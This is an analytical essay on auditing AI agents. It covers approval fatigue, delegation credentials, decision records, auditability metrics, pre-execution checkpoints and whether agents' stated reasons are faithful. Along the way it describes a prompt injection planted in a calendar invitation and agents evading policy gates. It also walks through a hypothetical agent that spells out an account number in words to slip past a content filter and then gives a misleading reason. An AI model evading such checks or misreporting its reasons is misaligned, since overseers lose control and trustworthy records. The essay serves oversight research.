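According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfectly careful user would do the same if 97% of requests were harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but people can dislike a plan for many reasons that don't apply to a single command.

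Its experiment is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task in a test environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. However, the testers might have been more careful if their own projects had been at stake. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands.

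People did somewhat better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), but they still approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions they saw in prompts. The highest rate came from people who had written their own permission rules. The paper cautions that this doesn't show the rules made them less careful, because they saw only the actions their rules referred to them.

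Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it collected. Of those 105, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts; some involved both. Because people file reports only when something goes wrong, the collection can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval ends well.

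Experienced users may supervise agents less by approving each action and more by interrupting. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, citing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Blockchain News, describing the same study, reports that new users interrupt the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. So a user with an almost empty approval log may still be watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. The interruption log would provide some evidence of this, but an auditor couldn't tell from it whether an experienced user was watching during the other 91% of turns.

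### Does a recorded approval prove oversight?

After a failure, a firm may produce its approval log as proof that a person oversaw the agent. The log shows that someone using a particular account had a chance to stop the action, but not whether they exercised any judgement. Approvals are nearly worthless as evidence of oversight when reviewers approve most unsafe actions. Suppose that one in ten requested actions is unsafe, and that reviewers approve every safe action and 86.4% of the unsafe ones, as Anthropic's testers did. Then 8.8% of the approved actions are unsafe, compared with 10% before review.

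Hossain and colleagues tested whether better approval screens produce better approvals. Each of their 80 volunteers made 12 decisions using one of four screens, and half the proposed actions were unsafe. The most elaborate screen showed the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action, and a sentence describing the action's consequence, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the supporting events. It did not flag actions that broke the rules.

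| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The same details, the original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

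If one in ten requested actions were unsafe, about 6.2% of the actions approved on the first screen would be unsafe, compared with 3.0% on the last. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of organising those facts by consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on links across several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either screen.

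The reply therefore seems right, at least for reviewers with few decisions to make and reason to expect trouble. The volunteers' sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and every second proposal was bad. An employee who sees one bad proposal in a thousand is unlikely to spend 33 seconds on each proposal. The consequence sentence also has to come from software that traces the data's origin. When Hossain and colleagues tested their software separately, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would get no warning of the rest.

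Asking reviewers for approval less often might keep them attentive. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and refers the rest to a person. In a simulation with assumed rates of fatigue, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that reducing the number of prompts helped only if the important ones remained. An attacker could also avoid a prompt by splitting a payment into small pieces, unless the firm had set a limit on the total. Guo and colleagues tried training models to predict when a user would want to step in. The best model was correct on 85.3% of steps, the same as a rule that never predicts an intervention, though the model did anticipate some of them.

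An approval record is much stronger evidence if the firm stored the screen, the omitted facts, the timing and the choices, and if it knows from tests how often its reviewers catch a bad action. Increasingly, software makes the decision instead of a person. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have by default sent each tool call to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks it. The record of such a decision should name the classifier, its version and the rule it applied. If the harness writes "approved" under the user's name, an auditor may hold that person responsible for an action they were never shown.

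## Linking each action to an agent and a person

The events in the email run list "the agent" as the actor, but the database's own log would probably list a service account such as `svc-crm`, which is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. If five agents share that account, a reader can't tell from a log entry which agent made the query or which employee asked for the work.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) use the term "attribution gap" for cases where an agent's login is valid but nobody can trace its call to a task that a person authorised. Their review of 89 sources cites an industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They infer that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack this accountability.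 That doesn't follow, because a firm that can trace actions in nine of its ten environments would still fall outside the 28%.

### Four identities

An auditor needs to know four things about the actor, and a service account is only one of them.

| Identity | In the email run | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | the model that wrote both drafts | behaviour may change when the firm switches models |
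| Running instance | the copy of the agent started at 14:02 for this task | other copies may have different instructions and tools |
| Account | `svc-crm` | it determines what the database allows |
| Person | the employee who asked for the email | the agent was using this person's authority |

An instance's tools can change even when its code does not. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that a firm approved to read a calendar but that later gains access to email or payments. The firm should therefore store each instance's instructions and list of tools, and log a hash of them. Surapani and colleagues also suggest tying the agent's credential to such a hash, so that any change would require someone to authorise the agent again.

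The person an agent acts for may not be the person responsible for running it. Infosecurity Magazine recommends giving every agent a named owner and recording who approved it. In the email case, the owner might be the head of customer service. An agent that runs every night may have an owner even though nobody asked for that night's work. When the firm retires an agent, it should keep the identity record so that the identifiers in old logs can still be matched to that agent.

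### How permission passes from a person to a tool

Most online services already let a person delegate limited access to a program. OAuth, the usual standard, lets a calendar service read someone's flight bookings without having their airline password. The calendar service receives an access token, a piece of data that the airline accepts as proof of permission.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend this arrangement to agents with three tokens:

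- The **user's ID token** comes from an identity provider, the service that handles logins, and identifies the person.
- The **agent-ID token** identifies the agent and can include its documentation, abilities and limitations.
- The **delegation token** gives the agent permission to act for the person. The person signs it, and it contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes. It also includes the limits of the permission, an expiry time or a way to revoke it, and optionally an address for audit records.

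A service checks the signature and both references before it grants access. This keeps the person and the agent separate, and an agent can't extend its own permission without invalidating the signature.

Suppose that two agents now share the email task. The email agent writes to the customer, and a records agent looks things up for it. The records agent is a sub-agent, meaning that another agent gives it part of a task. Permission would pass between them as follows:

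1. At 14:02:00, the employee asks the email agent to answer a customer's question about a delivery. The employee lets it read that customer's record and send that customer one email before 14:30.
2. The email agent receives a credential with those limits.
3. At 14:02:03, the email agent asks the records agent to find the delivery. The records agent receives a narrower credential, which lets it read the customer's name, account number and delivery status until 14:05 and doesn't let it send anything.
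4. At 14:02:05, the records agent queries the database, which checks the credential and the chain behind it before returning the three fields.

This sequence of people and agents is the delegation chain. If $P_0$ is what the employee may do, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the permissions of the email agent and the records agent, then each must fit inside the one before:

$$P_2 \subseteq P_1 \subseteq P_0$$

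*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the same login standards, requires services to check the whole chain and enforce this narrowing at every step, but only recommends time limits.

Agents often describe tasks to each other in ordinary language, so the receiving agent might misunderstand a task's limits. South and colleagues propose that it reply with its own structured version of those limits, such as read-only access to two named columns. The user or the sending agent approves this version, and the system logs it before the work begins.

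### What to log at each step

| Step | What to log |
|---|---|
| The employee grants permission | the employee's identity and original words, the limits they accepted, the time and the expiry |
| The email agent receives a credential | the credential's identifier, the agent instance and the permitted actions |
| The email agent passes on the lookup | both instances, the wording of the subtask, the narrower limits and the parent credential |
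| The database checks the query | the search terms, the state of the chain at that moment, the rule applied, the decision and the data returned |

The log should contain an identifier or hash of each credential instead of the credential itself, because anyone who can read a working access token in the log might be able to use it. Surapani and colleagues would also record links from each action to the information that influenced it, and they consider these links the most resource-intensive item to store and search.

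The log needs a separate entry for the state of the chain because a credential can look valid after the permission behind it has ended. In a test that Surapani and colleagues propose, a user lets an agent query a database for an hour but withdraws permission after 45 minutes. The agent tries a query at minute 50. Its token doesn't expire for another ten minutes, so a log with only the token would make this query look authorised. The log should show when the user withdrew permission and what information the database had when it decided. If the withdrawal notice reached the database only at minute 52, the database's decision was reasonable given the information it had, and the fault lies in how the firm passes on revocations.

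### What current credentials leave out

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can exchange one token for another, either to impersonate a user or to act as the user's delegate. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that an agent impersonating a user replays the user's token, which destroys accountability, while a delegation token identifies the user in the `sub` field and the agent in a separate `act` field.

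The standard also lets a token list earlier agents, but *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that it has no common rules for preserving and checking the chain of agents across several exchanges. The draft proposes six formats, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether it is only declared or also verified. For now, the database in the email run might receive reliable information about the records agent and the employee but not about the email agent between them.

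Surapani and colleagues checked three arrangements against requirements they had written: a tool server using the Model Context Protocol and OAuth, Amazon's Bedrock Agents, and a hypothetical workflow between two organisations. None carried the human sponsor's identity through to the final call. In Bedrock Agents, for instance, the service can attribute every call to the agent's assigned role but not to a person. When one Bedrock agent calls another, it relies on that role's permissions instead of a narrowed share of the user's authority. The comparison is based on specifications and documentation, not on audits of firms using the systems. A firm could still record the employee's name in its own trace, but the database could not verify it.

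Describing the permission precisely is harder than transmitting it. A standard OAuth permission such as `email.send` lets an agent send email but doesn't limit the purpose, recipient or content. Software has to turn "answer this customer's question" into limits that a database and mail server can enforce. If the agent's own model does this, it writes the rules that will govern it, and a malicious document could cause it to make them too permissive. South and colleagues have a model draft the rules and a person review them, but acknowledge that the person may miss mistakes.

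Narrow permissions for individual tools also don't limit what an agent can learn by combining data from several tools. Someone's calendar, location and contacts might together reveal a relationship that none reveals alone. In the literature they reviewed, Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits such combinations according to the user's task.

When an agent calls another organisation's agent, each organisation may verify only its immediate partner, and neither may learn promptly that the other has revoked a permission. Sending the full chain of delegation would help but would disclose more about the people and tasks involved. South and colleagues' design has a similar privacy problem within a single chain, since the identity provider can track which services an agent uses. The design may also require the user to sign in separately for each service.

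### If the records agent borrows the employee's login

Developers may find it easier to let the records agent use the employee's existing login than to issue it a new credential. The query works just as well, but sharing the login makes the database's log much less useful.

| | Narrow credential | Employee's login |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the log | employee | employee |
| Agents in the log | records agent, called by email agent | none |
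| Data within reach | three fields for one customer | everything the employee may read |
| Permission ends | 14:05 | when the employee's session ends |
| To stop the agent | revoke its credential | end the employee's session |

The chain breaks between the records agent and the database. The harness recorded the handover from the email agent, and the database recorded a query by the employee, but no shared credential connects the two entries. An investigator could try to match them by time, but this would fail if the employee had also opened the same customer's record at about 14:02. The database would then hold two queries under one name, and the employee could not show which was the agent's.

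Nian and colleagues measure this kind of loss by attribution completeness, the fraction of actions whose full chain an auditor can recover. If the email run has four relevant actions (the handover, the query, the approval and the sending) and only the query has a broken chain, the score is 75%. But the query is the action that retrieved the private information, so a firm should check the score separately for actions that involve sensitive data.

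### Separating the agent from its approver

A delegation chain is also of little use if an agent can approve its own requests or change an action after someone approves it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) divides the work among four roles. A planner proposes an action, a policy gate decides whether to allow it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor reviews the ledger, a running list of decisions and results. The agent can't modify the gate, its rules or the ledger. Each approval works once and only for the exact bytes approved, so an auditor can match it to one action.

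Jing tested eight versions of the system on 313 cases. Without controls, 98.3% of 117 workable attempts to evade the rules succeeded, compared with 7.7% in the full system. These figures assume that a person approved every action the gate referred to them, so an attentive reviewer might block more attempts. Much of the improvement came from the sandbox, the operating system's limits on what the agent's programs can change. Without it, 30.8% of attempts succeeded.

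The 7.7% figure relies partly on a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran attempts in the real sandbox, five of the 66 that gave a usable test (7.6%) took effect. The simulation had not predicted that any of these five would take effect, so the close match between the two rates is limited evidence of its accuracy.

Tying each approval to a file's exact bytes had a clearer benefit. Jing made 31 attempts to alter an approved action or misuse an approval. The system blocked 61.3% of them without a final check of those bytes and 90.3% with it.

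The full system also refused six of 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%), with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 22%. Jing traces these refusals to mismatched settings that let the gate allow work in some folders where the sandbox did not. A firm could probably avoid many such refusals by setting the gate and the sandbox to allow the same folders.

The ledger was complete when Jing ran the cases one at a time, but it lost entries when several processes wrote to it together:

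| Processes writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

These losses matter for delegation because agents that share a task may well write at the same time. An auditor might need three entries to reconstruct a chain: the employee's grant, the handover and the query. If losses were independent, all three would survive about 74% of the time with two writers and 32% with eight. A lock that made processes take turns eliminated the losses in repeated tests with up to eight writers, though each write took about 4.5 times as long. The delay seems acceptable for records of who authorised what.

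Jing worked alone on a single Windows computer and didn't test agents that collude. Two agents could defeat the separation by approving each other's requests, even if each had its own credential and the ledger recorded every step.

### Permission and causation

A complete delegation chain shows who was allowed to act, but not who caused the harm. In the email run, the employee was allowed to let the email agent read the record, the email agent was allowed to request three fields from the records agent, and the database was allowed to return them. If the account number still reached the wrong reader, the chain would be the same whether the model had included it unnecessarily, the employee had asked for it, or the rule had failed to detect it in the second draft.

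A breach of permission may also be unrelated to the harm. If the records agent used the employee's login but read only the same three fields, it broke the firm's rules and made the log unreliable. But the disclosure would have happened anyway, because the narrow credential also covered the account number.

Sometimes the person who caused an action isn't in the delegation chain. Surapani and colleagues describe a calendar assistant that a user asks to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The system refuses because the user hadn't delegated access to salary data or permission to send email. If the user had granted both permissions earlier, a check of the chain alone would have found nothing wrong. The chain would list the user and the assistant but not the invitation's author. Surapani and colleagues therefore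 keep one graph of who passed authority to whom and another of where information came from. An investigator needs the second graph to find the invitation, and further evidence to establish what caused the action.

Legal responsibility is a separate matter. South and colleagues explain that, under the doctrine of apparent authority, a firm can be responsible for an act it never authorised if a reasonable outsider would think its agent had permission. It is still uncertain how this doctrine applies to AI agents. They also cite a case in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its online chatbot. The judge held the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of its digital infrastructure.

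## Decision records that can be checked against a rule

The delegation chain shows who had permission for each action in the email run. To judge whether the run broke a rule, an auditor also needs the drafts, the rule's wording that day, the result of the check and the approval, which are probably in four different systems. A decision record combines them in a single entry. The firm writes one each time an agent proposes an action that a rule covers, even if the action never takes place.

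### The email run as decision records

Suppose the firm's content rule blocks any outgoing email that contains an account number, and its approval rule is "no email with customer data without prior approval". The agent tried twice to send an email, so there are two records.

| Part | Attempt at 14:02:08 | Attempt at 14:02:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | employee's request of 14:02:00 | the same request |
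| Information consumed | one customer's name, account number and delivery status | the same fields and the notice of the block |
| Stated reason | "Answers the customer's question" | "Flagged passage removed" |
| Proposed action | send draft 1 to the customer | send draft 2 to the customer |
| Rule and version | content rule, version 7 | content rule, version 7; approval rule, version 3 |
| Verdict | block | pass; hold for approval |
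| Approval | none requested | employee, draft 2, 14:02:13 |
| Execution | none | harness, 14:02:14 |
| Effect | none | mail server accepted the message |

Each record also contains the identifier of the one before it, which links the records into a decision chain. An auditor can start from the email in the complaint and follow the chain back to the blocked draft, the database query and the employee's request.

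The record gives the rule's version because the date alone may not show which wording was in force. The software in *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) selects a version only if its date, transition rule, and the cases and actions it covers all fit. Otherwise, it flags the case. The software also checks authority separately from access. In the paper's payout example, a junior underwriter has access to the system but no authority to take that action in that case.

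The decision record in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes a report from each enforcement component on whether it carried out its instruction, because a verdict of "block" on an email doesn't prove that the email was stopped. The record also lists the policy clauses that produced the decision, so that the policy's author can find the wording responsible if the decision is disputed.

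Control software often keeps much less. It receives one proposed action, admits or rejects it, and logs the verdict. *Brain API* (2026) compared such a log with a fuller record that includes the alternatives the system considered. The fuller record contained answers to all six of the paper's auditor questions and the log contained answers to two, but two of the questions were about alternatives, which that kind of log never includes. More usefully, the fuller record was enough to work out which option should have won, and this matched the actual choice in all ten decisions. The check assumes the recorded verdicts are correct, so it wouldn't catch a rule that the software had applied wrongly.

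Even a detailed format may leave out what a particular rule needs. In Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for its toolkit for governing agents, the approver and the policy version are optional fields. Someone could currently alter either one without changing the hash that protects the entry, though Microsoft plans to fix this. The toolkit can also reconstruct a decision from several sources. It usefully marks each value as observed or inferred, and it calculates a completeness score, the fraction of five required fields it could fill. Approval isn't one of the five, so the email's reconstructed record could score 100% even if nobody could tell whether a person had approved it. By default, the toolkit searches the audit log only five seconds either side of the decision. For an email released at 14:02:14, that search would miss the block at 14:02:08, though a later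 search by trace identifier might find it.

### The five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues derive their five dimensions from what an auditor has to deliver, which they write as

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here $s$ is the action, $c$ is its context, $\nu$ is the verdict (comply or violate) under a stated rule, $r$ is the responsible component or chain, and $\sigma$ is whatever protects the record from alteration. Each dimension supplies one of these and has two metrics.

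The table below applies the metrics to the log in the original complaint, which had one entry for the database query and one for the sent email. It counts four actions that matter (the query, the blocked attempt, the approval and the sending) and six phases, because the two drafts and the rule check are also phases. It assumes that both entries give the agent and the time, and that the email's entry also gives the recipient. The firm has three rules: the approval rule, one requiring a privacy officer to see any blocked draft, and one allowing agents to send email only in office hours.

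| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Two-entry log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | action coverage rate | share of relevant actions in the record | 2 of 4 |
| | record fidelity | average share of needed fields, for recorded actions | 62.5% |
| Lifecycle coverage | lifecycle phase coverage | share of phases the record shows | 2 of 6 |
| | gap burden | steps, or time, in the missing phases | 4 steps |
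| Policy checkability | structural policy decidability rate | share of rules the record can settle | 1 of 3 |
| | audit detection latency | time from a violation until the record reveals it | undefined |
| Responsibility attribution | attribution completeness | share of actions with a full chain | 0 of 4 |
| | attribution chain depth | average number of links recovered | 0.5 |
| Evidence integrity | integrity strength | scale from 0 (no protection) to 3 (signed entries) | 0 |
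| | verification cost | time needed to verify the record | nothing to verify |

For record fidelity, the query needs four fields (agent, time, search terms and data returned) and has two of them. The email also needs four (agent, time, recipient and text) and has three. The average is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2}{4} + \frac{3}{4}\right) = 62.5\%$$

A log can have full coverage but low fidelity. If it lists the name of every tool call and nothing else, an auditor can reconstruct almost nothing from it.

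Nian and colleagues define a run as auditable if seven of the ten metrics reach thresholds that the firm sets. The other three (detection latency, chain depth and verification cost) measure how slow or laborious an audit will be. A high score on one metric can't make up for a low score on another, which seems right, but they offer no guidance on where to set the thresholds. The averages can also mislead, because a firm could score 99% for fidelity and still lack the one field that a complaint depends on.

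Nian and colleagues argue informally that five dimensions are enough because each one supplies part of the verdict. That argument depends on the verdict being complete. The verdict doesn't cover harm, which the email could have caused without breaking any rule.

### Rules that the record can't settle

Some rules are structural, meaning that software can check them from recorded fields. "No email with customer data without prior approval" is roughly of this kind. Checking a structural rule can have three outcomes: comply, violate and undecidable, which Nian and colleagues write as $\bot$. Let $F_\pi$ be the fields that rule $\pi$ requires, $S_\pi$ the steps that could supply them, and $\hat{F}(s)$ the fields that an auditor can recover about step $s$. Their proposition is that

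$$\text{if some } f \in F_\pi \text{ is missing from } \hat{F}(s) \text{ for every } s \in S_\pi, \text{ then } \pi = \bot$$

The proof is short. Deciding the rule requires all the required fields, and no step supplies $f$, so the rule is undecidable. Nian and colleagues admit that this isn't a deep result, but it has a large practical consequence. If a firm leaves one field out of its log format, a whole class of rules becomes uncheckable, however many events the firm logs.

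*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains why an auditor can't just make a best guess. If two histories leave identical records, but the firm followed the rule in only one of them, anyone who reads only the records must give the same answer for both. Whether that answer is "comply" or "violate", it will be wrong for one of the histories.

For the email, let $D$ be whether it contains customer data, $t_A$ the time at which someone approved that exact draft, and $t_S$ the time at which the harness sent it. The approval rule is then

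$$\text{comply} \iff D = \text{no, or } t_A \text{ exists and } t_A < t_S$$

| Field | Log format with an approval field | Log format without one |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data in the email | yes | yes |
| Draft sent | draft 2 | draft 2 |
| Approval | employee, draft 2, 14:02:13 | no such field |
| Time sent | 14:02:14 | 14:02:14 |
| Verdict | comply | undecidable |

Without the field, an auditor cannot tell whether the employee approved the draft or the harness sent it without asking, because both would leave the same record, shown in the right-hand column.

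If the firm records every approval and the approval field for this email reads "none", the email broke the rule. But in many logs, a missing entry could mean either that nobody approved the email or that nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues note the same ambiguity for whole phases of a run and suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase may be necessary.

Zhao illustrates the difference with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm's rule requires a person to approve a grant, issued by a separate authorisation server, that names the recipient and includes a hash of the attachment. Three of its emails turn out differently:

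- For one email, the agent's log, the server's log and the mail gateway's log all agree, and the grant came before the sending. The email complied.
- For another, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation under the user's name, but the server has no matching grant. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the rule.
- For the last, the agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The email is undecidable, and Zhao says it would be an error to report a violation. The lost log is a separate failing, which the auditor should report as such.

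That rule requires a grant, so the confirmation in the chat window is not enough, though it may well have been sincere. The email firm's rule just says "approval", so an auditor would first have to decide whether a click in the agent's own window counts. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) gives an example of a more precise approval entry, which records the person, the agent, the rule and its version, the time, and a hash of the item approved.

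The proposition is too strict for rules with conditions. If the email had contained no customer data, it would have complied whether or not anyone approved it. But because approval is a required field, the email would count as undecidable under the proposition if that field were missing. Software that checks rules should work out which fields it needs for each case.

Even when software can check a rule, the result may be wrong because the record is wrong. If a scanner fills in the field for customer data and misses the account number and name in an email, the field will read "no" and the email will pass. Nian and colleagues' method doesn't cover rules that depend on meaning, such as one against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, and they list these as an open problem.

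Firms usually make claims about all their emails, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao calls such a claim auditable if it specifies the rule and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and how the records determine the verdict. One clear exception refutes the claim. Supporting it is much harder, because the firm must also show that no email is missing from the records. Zhao has not tested the method on real records.

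### Checking an action before it happens

The surest way to have an approval on record before an email goes out is to hold the email until the approval exists. Pre-execution mediation does this with a checkpoint between the model's tool call and the tool. Nian and colleagues describe one called Aegis, which two members of their team helped to build:

1. It extracts the text from the call's arguments.
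2. It scans the text for signs of risk and applies the firm's rules.
3. It allows the call, blocks it, or marks it "pending" and holds it for a person.
4. It records the call, the decision and any output, whatever the decision was.

In the email run, the checkpoint would block draft 1 and hold draft 2 until the employee approved it. The checkpoint records pending calls and approvals as separate states, so an auditor could tell whether each email that passed through it followed the approval rule.

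Some checkpoints examine only the proposed call, while others keep a history and check how calls relate to each other. The approval rule needs the history because it depends on an earlier event. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that such a check works only if the monitor observed that event. If the employee approved the draft in a system that doesn't report to the checkpoint, the checkpoint would still hold the email.

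Nian and colleagues report that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated test, including attempts to inject instructions, misuse tools and steal data. It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. Users would not notice this delay, since a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Calls held for human review must also wait for the reviewer's decision.

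The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a filter that missed 6% of attacks would still block 48 random ones about one time in twenty. People also picked the test attacks rather than sampling them at random, and a real attacker can keep changing an attack until one version gets through. The backdoor that AgentSpy missed broke none of its rules, and a hand-picked test set may contain few attacks like it.

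The false-positive rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 2.6%. The harmless calls were tasks such as database lookups, file reads and text processing. An ordinary email to a customer is harder to tell from a disclosure, so the rate could be higher for a firm whose agents mostly write to customers. Even at 1.2%, a firm with 1,000 runs a day and 20 tool calls per run would get 240 false alarms a day, enough that reviewers may stop reading them carefully.

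The results show that a checkpoint can write detailed records without slowing the agent down much. But Aegis records only the immediate caller and the session, so a firm would have to add the full delegation chain from its credentials.

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes letting reviewers modify an action as well as approve or deny it. If the employee edits draft 2 before approving it, the software should store the result as draft 3 and check it against the content rule again. Otherwise the approval and the check would refer to draft 2, which nobody sent.

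### Recording intent, observation and inference

An auditor can check whether an agent followed the approval rule without knowing the agent's reasons, but an engineer who has to fix the agent would like to know them. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) propose an Agent Execution Record, in which the agent fills in three fields at each step. *Intent* is why it chose the action, *observation* is what it concluded from the result, and *inference* is how that conclusion affects its plan.

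In one example, an agent investigates why users can't connect to a database. In step 1, it looks up the database's addresses to rule out a network problem. It concludes that they are healthy and infers that it should check the listeners, the programs that accept connections. In step 2, it finds no listener on the third machine and revises its plan. The record keeps both plans and a pointer to the step that prompted the revision. For the final diagnosis, that the machine ran out of memory, the record lists the steps that support it and the explanations the agent rejected.

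Vispute and Kadam argue that software can't reliably recover these reasons later. An agent might check the listeners as part of a systematic search or because it noticed a telling code in the error message, and the tool calls would be identical. The model's text may mention the reason, but the wording varies so much that it would be difficult to compare a thousand runs. With fixed fields, a firm could count how often its agents change their plans after the first step. It could also give a new model the recorded tool results and check whether that model reaches the same conclusions.

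This is still mostly a design. Vispute and Kadam have deployed an early version but have not yet carried out their planned evaluation. The format also works only if the agent fills in the fields when prompted.

Their own example shows why someone should check the fields. In step 1 the agent ran `nslookup`, which looks up the addresses for a name. It recorded that all three addresses were responding, and later ruled out a network fault because step 1 had supposedly shown that every machine was reachable. An address lookup doesn't test either claim. A reader can spot the mistake only because the record also contains the command and its output.

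### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph represents a run as a network of items and the relations between them. The W3C PROV standard has three kinds of item: entities, which are data; activities, which are processes; and agents, which are the people or software responsible for them (*PROV-AGENT*, 2025). *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, defines nine relations for language-model agents. Four of them are enough to sketch the email run as a graph.

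| Link in the email run | Relation | How someone establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read the customer record | use | the harness logs it |
| The account number in the draft came from that record | derive | by comparing the two texts |
| The delivery status justifies the sentence "your parcel is late" | support | a person or model judges it, or the agent claims it |
| The rewrite would have been different without the block notice | depend on | by running the step again without the notice |

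The survey separates these relations because information can influence an action without justifying it. If the customer record had listed the wrong delivery date, it would have shaped the email but would not have supported a true statement. Unlike a trace, which can link two steps by timing alone, the graph links them only when there is evidence that one affected the other.

Links also differ by origin. The software that ran the agent records instrumented links, while a person or model adds inferred links afterwards. Declared links are the agent's own claims, and the survey ranks them as the weakest. An agent's stated reason for an action is a declared link, even in a perfectly secure log.

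The Agent Execution Record's intent, observation and inference fields are all declared in this sense, so they show only what the agent reported. Because the fields are fixed, runs are easy to compare. A graph can show how the account number got into the email even if the agent never mentioned it, but the harness supplies only the simplest links, so someone has to trace the rest. The graph would be more useful for investigating the customer's complaint, and the execution record for finding habits across thousands of runs. It is hard to know how accurate such graphs are in practice, because none of the benchmarks catalogued in the survey by Wang and colleagues tested the complete chain.

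### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A model can write a sensible reason that had little to do with its action. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes two earlier sets of experiments on this. Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts, for example by suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the options of a multiple-choice question. The cues affected the models' answers without any corresponding change in the written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into the reasoning, or replaced it with meaningless filler, and checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to reach it. The results varied with the model and the task.

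Newer models write long passages of reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning and the answer can differ. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines such cases in openly available models. A decision record should therefore state whether a reason came from the reasoning or from the answer. If the provider encrypts the reasoning, the firm may have only the version in the answer. There is also no agreed figure for how faithful models are because, according to *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), the result is sensitive to the classifier that scores the text.

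In the email run, the agent gave "Flagged passage removed" as its reason for draft 2. It may have written that after spelling out the account number in words to get past the content rule. The objection is therefore serious for anyone who treats the stated reason as an explanation.

Vispute and Kadam accept that an agent may rationalise or produce empty phrases, but reply that medical case notes and written legal opinions are also self-reported, and people still rely on them for audits. The comparison gives the agent too much credit, since a doctor can answer questions under oath and lose a licence for falsifying notes. Their suggestion to check an agent's stated reasons against its behaviour is more convincing. For example, if an agent often says it will rule out a network fault, a firm can count how often it then runs a network test.

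An auditor can usually tell whether an agent followed a rule without relying on the agent's stated reason, which is the only part of the record without a second source. For draft 2, the auditor can compare the request with the employee's message, the information the agent used with the database's log, the approval with the approval system, and the text with the recipient's copy. The auditor can also rerun both rules on the stored draft, using the versions in force at the time. If the draft spells out the account number in words, a person comparing the drafts will find it whatever reason the agent gave.

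Vispute and Kadam's design automates some of this by intercepting tool calls, commands and file changes outside the agent's control and comparing them with what the agent reported. In their example, an agent says it searched in Montreal, but the intercepted call shows that it searched in Ashburn. This exposes the error without anyone having to decide whether the agent's reasoning was faithful. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) sensibly adds that a record calling something "verified" should name who checked it, what evidence they used and how independent they were of the agent.

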